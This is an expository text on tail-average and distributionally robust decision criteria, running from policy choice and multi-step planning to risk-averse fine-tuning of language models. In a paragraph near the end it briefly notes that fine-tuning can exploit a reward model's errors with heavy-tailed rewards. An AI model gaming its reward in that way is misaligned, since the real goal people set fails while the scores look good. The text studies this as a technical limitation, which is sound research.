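Even when the data are correct, the cutoff can be unstable if few people have outcomes near it. Mulumudi and colleagues measure how concentrated people are around the cutoff with the *quantile margin*, the share of people within a small distance $r$ of the cutoff, divided by $r$. If the margin is at least $m_0>0$, a small change of size $\delta$ in the distribution moves the cutoff by at most a constant times $\delta/m_0$. A change of size $\delta$ can alter the outcomes of a share $\delta$ of people by any amount and everyone else's by up to $\delta$.

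Suppose $\alpha=0.25$ and a study has 1,000 applicants, of whom 250 earn $2,000 and 750 earn $12,000. The office can offer a course to everyone or to no one. The course would raise the higher earners' earnings by $3,000 each and cost the lower earners $10 each in bus fares.

| People in the poorer cluster | Cutoff without the course | Tail average without the course | Tail average with the course |
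|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | anywhere from $2,000 to $12,000 | $2,000 | $1,990 |
| 249 | $12,000 | $2,040 | $2,042 |

Moving one person from the poorer cluster to the other changes the decision from no course to a course for everyone, which raises average earnings by about $2,250.

If the true share of the poorer cluster is exactly 25%, the cutoff in a sample is $12,000 about half the time, however large the sample. The decision is less fragile, because the office wrongly offers the course only if the poorer cluster's share of the sample is below about 24.92%. That happens in about 48% of samples of 1,000 but only about 3% of samples of a million. The tail average never jumps, so a tiny change in the data can reverse the decision only when the two policies have almost the same tail average. In this example the wrong choice costs the worst-off quarter $10 each. However, a reversal can abruptly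 change the outcomes that the criterion ignores. An office that gave the mean a weight of 10% would offer the course in both samples, by a margin of more than $200.

Mulumudi and colleagues overstate the instability when they claim that, whenever the margin is zero, an arbitrarily small change can move a unique cutoff by a fixed distance, regardless of sample size. If the cutoff $q$ is unique, then for any distance $c > 0$, fewer than a fraction $\alpha$ of people lie at or below $q-c$ and more than $\alpha$ lie below $q+c$. A change too small to reverse either inequality leaves the cutoff within $c$ of where it was. For example, if the density near the cutoff is proportional to the distance from it, a change of size $\delta$ moves the cutoff by about $\sqrt\delta$, which is much larger than $\delta$ when $\delta$ is small but still shrinks to zero. A jump of fixed size in samples of any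 size requires an empty gap in the distribution exactly at $\alpha$, as in the example above, and the cutoff is then not unique.

For heavy-tailed losses with infinite variance, they also construct two options, one strictly better than the other, such that adding or deleting one record can reverse the choice. If losses have finite moments only up to order $p$, between 1 and 2, the probability of drawing a sample where this happens is at least of order $n^{1-p}/(\log n)^2$. It shrinks slowly as the sample grows. The heavy tail must be on the bad side, so this concerns an insurer but not an office whose worst possible outcome is zero earnings.

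### Where the robust choice is the ordinary one

In some settings the cutoff and the outliers matter less, because planning for the worst population leads to the same policy as maximizing the mean.

Mo and colleagues pointed out that if every treatment rule is allowed, the best rule stays the same under any covariate shift, because reweighting different kinds of people doesn't change which kinds gain from treatment on average.

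The result also holds for the tail of expected outcomes, because the same rule gives every kind of person the highest possible average, and raising some of these averages can't lower their tail. It holds for the within-group tail if the office compares the tail averages $T_1(x)$ and $T_0(x)$ instead of the means. It doesn't hold for the pooled tail unless the treatment only shifts each kind of person's outcomes up or down, because a new mix of people can move the shared cutoff $\eta^*$.

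If only outcomes can change, the worst case over a Wasserstein set of size $\varepsilon$ lowers every policy's mean by the same amount, so the mean-optimal policy stays optimal. Adjaho and Christensen also show that the worst-case mean cannot fall below the lowest possible outcome, and that a learned policy's regret under the robust criterion is no larger than its ordinary regret.

They state the same conclusion for a policy's *gain* over treating no one, but it has an exception. Training everyone in the invented town raises average earnings by $500. If $\varepsilon$ is $600, the guaranteed gain is -$100. Training no one has a gain of zero in every population, so it now has the higher guaranteed gain. An office that maximizes guaranteed average earnings trains everyone, while one that maximizes guaranteed gain trains no one.

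The adversary lowers the tail average most by using its whole budget on the worst-off fraction $\alpha$. The lowest tail average is therefore $W_\alpha(\pi)-\varepsilon/\alpha$, or the lowest possible outcome if that is higher. The deduction is again the same for every policy, so the tail-optimal policy stays tail-optimal. But the deduction is larger than for the mean, and a small budget can bring the guarantee down to the lowest possible outcome. In the job-training experiment, the poorest quarter average $531 under the best rule, so an average change of $133 per applicant, less than 1% of average earnings, brings the guarantee to zero. With larger changes, all the policies tie at zero.

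None of this holds if covariates can shift too. Adjaho and Christensen compare two invented populations. In both, the best policy has a mean of 1.5 and treating everyone gives 0.25. In one, the people with the largest effects are close to the line between treatment and no treatment. There the worst-case mean of the best policy falls twice as fast as $\varepsilon$ grows, and with a large enough set the policy does worse than treating everyone or no one.

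The third result, from *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* (Hu, Niu and colleagues, 2016), concerns classification when the divergence between the new population and the old is limited. If each case counts as simply right or wrong, a classifier's worst-case error rate depends only on its ordinary error rate, because the worst case can only shift weight from correctly classified cases to misclassified ones. The robust criterion therefore ranks classifiers as the ordinary error rate does, except that classifiers tie once their worst-case error reaches 100%.

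This carries over to yes-or-no outcomes. If a share $u$ of applicants would have no job under a policy, the tail average of employment is $\max(0,1-u/\alpha)$. Suppose 60% would have a job without training and 70% with it. At $\alpha=0.5$ the tail averages are 0.2 and 0.4, so the office trains everyone, as it would if it compared means. At $\alpha=0.25$ both tail averages are zero. The argument fails for earnings, which take many values, because two policies with the same mean can have very different tails.

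In practice, developers train classifiers on a smooth loss that penalizes confident mistakes more heavily. Hu and colleagues prove that robust training on such a loss is equivalent to ordinary training on a steeper loss, which makes the classifier more sensitive to outliers. They conclude that this does more harm than good in classification, and that researchers should restrict the adversary to plausible kinds of change.

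Later experiments with tail training partly support them. It did slightly worse than ordinary training for the worst group on the reoffending data and on the toxic comments. But on the celebrity photographs it raised accuracy for the worst group from 53.9% to 66.4%, while overall accuracy fell from 95.0% to 82.8%. Tail training therefore did not return the ordinary classifier there. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the ordinary classifier still has the lower error rate in the worst quarter of all cases, at 20% compared with about 69%. The gain went to a group that the researchers had named in advance and used to select the model.

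## Decisions over many steps and language models

The policies discussed so far act once on each person, but many real policies act repeatedly. A doctor adjusts a dose at each visit, and a training office may see the same applicant every year. The office then has to decide whether to protect the people with the lowest total outcomes at the end or to guard against a bad outcome at every step, and these two aims can lead to different choices.

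### The worst totals and the worst steps

The usual model is a *Markov decision process*. At each step a person is in some *state*, the policy picks an action, and she receives a *reward*. The next state is random, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action. Her *return* is the sum of her rewards, often with later rewards discounted. For the office, the state could be an applicant's record and the reward her earnings that year.

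Suppose a group of applicants joins a two-year programme. Half find a job in the first year and earn $20,000 over the two years, whatever the office does. The other half earn nothing in the first year. For the second year, the office can give them either a temporary post that pays $6,000 for certain or a course, after which they earn nothing or $14,000 with equal probability.

At the start, with $\alpha=0.5$, the worst-off half are the people who find no job. They average $7,000 with the course and $6,000 with the post, so the office plans the course. A year later it applies the same criterion to the people still out of work. The worst-off half of this smaller group get nothing from the course and $6,000 from the post, so the office switches to the post.

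This reversal is called *time inconsistency*. It happens because the worst-off half of the remaining people are only a quarter of the original group. The mean doesn't have this problem, because the average over everyone is the average of the later averages. An office that can't bind itself to the original plan should expect to end up with $6,000, not $7,000.

One way to avoid the reversal is to apply the tail average at every step, as *Stochastic Approximation for Risk-aware Markov Decision Processes* (2018) does for a general family of risk measures. With $r_t$ for the reward in step $t$ and $s_t$ for the state after it, the score is

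$$W_\alpha\big(r_1+W_\alpha(r_2+W_\alpha(r_3+\cdots\mid s_2)\mid s_1)\big).$$

The office works backwards. In the second year the post scores $6,000 and the course scores zero, so it chooses the post from the start.

But this criterion can be extremely cautious. At $\alpha=0.5$ an adversary can double the probability of bad luck at every step, so the unluckiest people can get four times their original weight after two steps and 1,024 times after ten. The score is also no longer the average for a fixed share of the people, which makes it harder to defend as a welfare criterion. If the office cares about how people fare over the whole programme, the tail average of the total seems the better choice, provided that the office can keep to its plan.

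### A budget for bad luck

The tail average of the return also has a robust reading. Chow, Tamar and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making*, let an adversary multiply each transition probability by a distortion $\delta_t$. The results must still be valid probabilities, and along every path the distortions must satisfy

$$\delta_1\,\delta_2\cdots\delta_T\le\frac1\alpha .$$

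The lowest mean return the adversary can produce is the tail average of the return at level $\alpha$. In the two-year example the budget is 2. The adversary uses all of it by doubling the probability of finding no job, from one half to one, so the odds for the course stay even and the mean is $7,000.

In the proof, multiplying the distortions along a path gives that path's density ratio. These ratios belong to the risk envelope, so no distortion can push the mean below the tail average. Conversely, any allowed reweighting of paths can be split into a product of distortions, one for each step.

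That second half works only if a distortion may depend on everything that has happened so far. Chow and colleagues let it depend only on the current state and the next one, which can make the adversary too weak. Suppose people earn $0 or $10,000 each year, with equal and independent chances, and the state at the start of the second year doesn't record what they earned in the first. At $\alpha=0.75$ the tail average of two-year earnings is about $6,667. An adversary that remembers the first year can reach this by raising the share who earn nothing that year to two-thirds, leaving those people's second-year chances unchanged, and making everyone else earn nothing in the second year. An adversary without this memory can't get the mean below about $8,333. If the state includes past earnings, it can also reach $6,667.

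Chow and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated vehicle crossing a map with 80 obstacles. They computed one policy that minimized mean cost and another that minimized conditional value-at-risk at $\alpha=0.11$, then moved each obstacle by one cell with probability one half. In 400 runs on altered maps, the mean-optimal policy failed more than 120 times and the cautious policy failed 5 times. On successful runs, the cautious policy's cost was about 4% higher. The guarantee didn't cover this change, because moving an obstacle can make a crash possible where the original map gave it probability zero, but keeping a wider distance from obstacles still helped.

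### Carrying the cutoff forward

The office can keep to its original plan by remembering the cutoff. For a fixed $\eta$, the cutoff formula reduces its task to minimizing the average shortfall of the total below $\eta$. To do this, it can add to each person's state the gap between $\eta$ and what she has earned so far. Each reward reduces the gap, and any positive gap left at the end is her shortfall. With the gap in the state, this is an ordinary problem about averages, so the office can solve it by working backwards from the last step, and then search for the best $\eta$.

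Suppose $\eta$ is $20,000 in the example. A woman without a job enters the second year with a gap of $20,000. The post would leave a gap of $14,000, and the course would leave a gap of either $20,000 or $6,000, an average of $13,000. The office, still judging her by the cutoff for the original group, chooses the course, as it had planned.

Chow and colleagues credit Nicole Bäuerle and Jonathan Ott with showing, in 2011, that an optimal policy needs only the current state and the running total. But the running total can take any value, so even a problem with a handful of states becomes one with infinitely many, which the office has to approximate on a grid.

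### A shortcut that fails

A popular alternative carries the tail level instead of the total. For a fixed policy, the tail average of the return $R$ satisfies

$$W_\alpha(R)=\min_{\xi}\sum_{s'}P(s')\,\xi(s')\,W_{\alpha\xi(s')}(R\mid s'),$$

where $P(s')$ is the probability of next state $s'$, and the distortions $\xi(s')$ lie between 0 and $1/\alpha$ and average 1. In the two-year example the distortion is 2 for people without a job, so their tail level rises from 0.5 to 1. The office should judge their second year by the ordinary mean, which favours the course. The level always stays between 0 and 1, so it is easier to put on a grid than a running total.

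Chow and colleagues turned this formula into a planning method that works backwards, picking the best action for every state and tail level. They claimed that it finds the optimal policy. Hau, Delage and colleagues (2023) proved in *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* that it may not, however fine the grid of tail levels.

In the counterexample, a person starts in one of two states with equal probability. In the first state, the policy chooses between 0 for certain and a gamble that loses 50 with probability 0.4 and wins 100 with probability 0.6. In the second, she gets 10. At $\alpha=0.5$ the true tail average is 0 with the certain payment and −14 with the gamble, so the best possible value is 0, but the method returns 4.

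The error comes from the order of moves. When the method works backwards, the adversary splits its weight between the two states first and the policy then responds with whichever action suits that split, but a real policy has to choose its action before the adversary moves. If the adversary puts all its weight on the first state, the tail level there rises to 1 and the policy takes the gamble, which has a mean of 40. The adversary's best split is 60% on the first state, at which both actions score 0 there, giving $0.6\times0+0.4\times10=4$. Since the two actions tie at that split, a planner could pick the gamble, expect a value of 4 and get −14.

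The formula remains correct for evaluating a policy whose actions don't depend on the tail level. Hau and colleagues also show that a similar decomposition finds the best policy for value-at-risk. That decomposition maximizes over how the tail level is split, and choosing an action is also a maximization, so the two can be done in either order.

*On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* (Godbout and Durand, 2025) shows where the error enters. The method's value for a policy is never below the true tail average, and can exceed it when the policy's actions depend on the running tail level. In the paper's example at $\alpha=0.5$, the method takes the level in one state to be 0.5 and picks the second of three actions, although the third is best. With the second action fixed, the worst half of outcomes all pass through this state, so its level should be 1, and at that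 level the same policy prescribes the first action.

They also prove that no single policy based on the state and the tail level is optimal for every starting level. In the example, starting at 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75 gives a level of 0.5 in that state, but each start needs a different action. They recommend planning for one chosen level, and say that methods that track the running total have the same restriction. That seems too pessimistic about those methods. The average shortfall below a given cutoff doesn't depend on $\alpha$, so an office that has solved the problem for every gap can use the same solution at every tail level, changing only the starting cutoff.

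### Fine-tuning on the worst responses

Language models generate text one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time, so researchers can treat writing a response as a decision process. The state is the text so far, and the action is the next token. The reward usually comes only at the end, so the state doesn't need to include a running total of rewards. Both the prompt and the model's choice of tokens are random.

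In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, people compare pairs of responses, and developers train a *reward model* to predict which ones people prefer. They then fine-tune the language model to raise its average reward, minus a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. A model with a high average reward can still give very bad responses on rare occasions. In *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues (2025) replaced the average over all responses with the average over those with the lowest rewards.

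In each round their method draws a batch of prompts, generates a response to each, and updates the model only on the responses with the lowest returns. If it did this from the start, the model would rarely be trained on good responses. So they began with a model already fine-tuned on good examples, used the whole batch for the first rounds, and then reduced the share to $\alpha$.

They tested GPT-2, a small early model, on completing film reviews positively and on completing online text without toxicity. The table shows average scores on the most negative or toxic prompts, where higher is better:

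| Task | Original model | Ordinary fine-tuning | Risk-averse fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | −2.61 | −1.16 | −0.44 |
| Online comments (Jigsaw) | 0.35 | 1.69 | 2.06 |
| RealToxicityPrompts | 1.66 | 2.56 | 2.83 |

The gain on film reviews is about two standard errors, since the scores varied a lot across three training runs. The text also became slightly less natural, as *perplexity*, which measures how poorly a model predicts a sample of ordinary text, rose from 44.3 to 47.4. Chaudhary and colleagues report that the risk-averse model also had a higher average reward across all prompts. No model could beat one that truly maximized that average, so part of the gain probably comes from pushing the risk-averse model harder towards high rewards. Consistent with this, lowering $\alpha$ from 0.4 to 0.2 raised the average reward from 1.57 to 1.76 and perplexity from 46.3 to 48.6.

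A method like this requires training a separate model for each tail level. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, trained one model that takes $\alpha$ as an input, so users can choose how cautious it is. They draw several responses to each prompt and use the cutoff formula, with a small neural network predicting the cutoff for each prompt and tail level. Another small network turns $\alpha$ into a mixture of five sets of extra parameters, adding about 1% to the model's size. Putting $\alpha$ into the prompt as text worked less well.

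Their main experiments used Pythia-70M, a tiny model by current standards. They trained it at levels 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 and tested it at the levels in between. These are the tail averages on a task that penalizes harmful responses:

| Model | $\alpha=0.2$ | $\alpha=0.4$ | $\alpha=0.6$ | $\alpha=0.8$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model for all levels | 8.54 | 8.71 | 9.08 | 9.19 |
| Separate model for each level | 8.58 | 8.73 | 9.10 | 9.21 |
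| Trained only for 0.1 | 8.48 | 8.68 | 9.06 | 9.14 |
| Trained only for 0.9 | 5.57 | 6.62 | 7.55 | 8.74 |

The single model nearly matches separate models, as Liu and colleagues set out to show, but so does the model trained only for $\alpha=0.1$. It is at most 0.1 behind at every level, and the standard deviation across runs is about 0.2. On this task a developer could train one cautious model and leave out the dial. A dial could still be useful because caution can make a model less helpful, which a score that measures only harm can't show. On film reviews the dial may matter more, since at $\alpha=0.8$ the single model scored 0.90 and the model trained for $\alpha=0.1$ scored 0.79, but there the runs varied by more than 0.2.

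### Prompts, responses and rewards

The two methods use different tails. Liu and colleagues average the worst responses to each prompt and then average over prompts, which is the within-group tail with prompts in place of covariates. The earlier method's algorithm ranks a whole batch with one response per prompt, which is closer to the pooled tail, so hard prompts can make up most of the tail. Liu and colleagues nevertheless describe the earlier method as having the same goal as theirs.

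A tail average over responses to a prompt protects a user who is unlucky or who asks repeatedly. If she generates $n$ responses and keeps one by any rule, no response becomes more than $n$ times as likely. The average reward of the response she keeps is therefore at least the tail average at $\alpha=1/n$. This tail average gives no protection if users start to send harder prompts.

A third kind of tail concerns the reward. Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, study a machine that learns from demonstrations what people want. Many reward functions may fit the same demonstrations, so they calculate a probability for each. They score a policy by its average return under each reward function, then choose the policy that maximizes a weighted average of the mean and the tail average of these scores.

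Suppose a cleaning robot has ten equally likely reward functions and meets a red patch on the floor. Crossing it is worth 10 under eight of them and −30 under the other two, where the patch is dangerous. A detour is worth 1 under all ten. Crossing has the higher mean, at 2, but at $\alpha=0.2$ its tail average is −30. If the robot maximizes a weighted average of the mean and the tail average, it should cross only if the mean has a weight of at least about 97%.

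| Tail over | Protects against | Doesn't protect against |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts, after averaging the responses to each | A harder mix of prompts | Rare bad responses to ordinary prompts |
| Responses to each prompt | Bad luck, or selection among several responses | A harder mix of prompts |
| Prompts and responses together | Both, within one joint limit | Prompts unlike any in the data |
| Possible reward functions | Wrong beliefs about what people want | Rare accidents under a known reward |

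Only the last tail deals with uncertainty about the goal, but it covers just the reward functions the designer considered possible. Brown and colleagues solved small problems with linear programming. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021) extends the method to continuous problems whose dynamics the learner doesn't know.

### When low reward isn't harm

Training a language model on the tail improves the responses that the reward model scores lowest, which may not be the most harmful. Suppose that of ten responses to a medical question, two are curt, with scores of 2 and 3, and one politely recommends a dangerous dose, with a score of 9. At $\alpha=0.2$ the tail consists of the two curt replies, so training makes them warmer but does not correct the dangerous dose.

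One of Chaudhary and colleagues' examples has a similar problem. The prompt is a review that calls a film awful and its plot stupid, then breaks off as it turns to the acting. The risk-averse model continues by calling the acting fantastic. The sentiment model scores this 0.69, compared with −1.50 for the ordinary model's continuation, although the review now contradicts itself.

Fine-tuning can also exploit a reward model's errors. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that if a learned reward occasionally gives extremely high scores, training with the usual penalty on drift from the original model can fail catastrophically on the real goal. The tail average should be less exposed to this, because a few enormous scores above the cutoff don't raise it, but it doesn't protect against a trick that raises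 the scores of most responses. The paper proposes a stricter penalty based on the Rényi divergence. As its order goes to infinity, this divergence depends only on the largest density ratio, the quantity that the tail average caps, but the penalty restricts the language model rather than an adversary.

Liu and colleagues checked their results by having a second language model rate safety from 0 to 10. On the harm task, the separate models won 53% to 56% of comparisons with the single model, so the finding that the single model nearly matches them doesn't depend entirely on the original scorer. Liu and colleagues say people would be better judges, and suggest having them rate several responses to each prompt and averaging the worst ratings.

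Even with a perfect reward model, this kind of training would mostly miss very rare harms. If one response in 10,000 is dangerous, it makes up only a thousandth of the tail at $\alpha=0.1$, even if it has the lowest score. A developer could lower $\alpha$, but would then need about 10,000 responses to a prompt to see one dangerous response on average.
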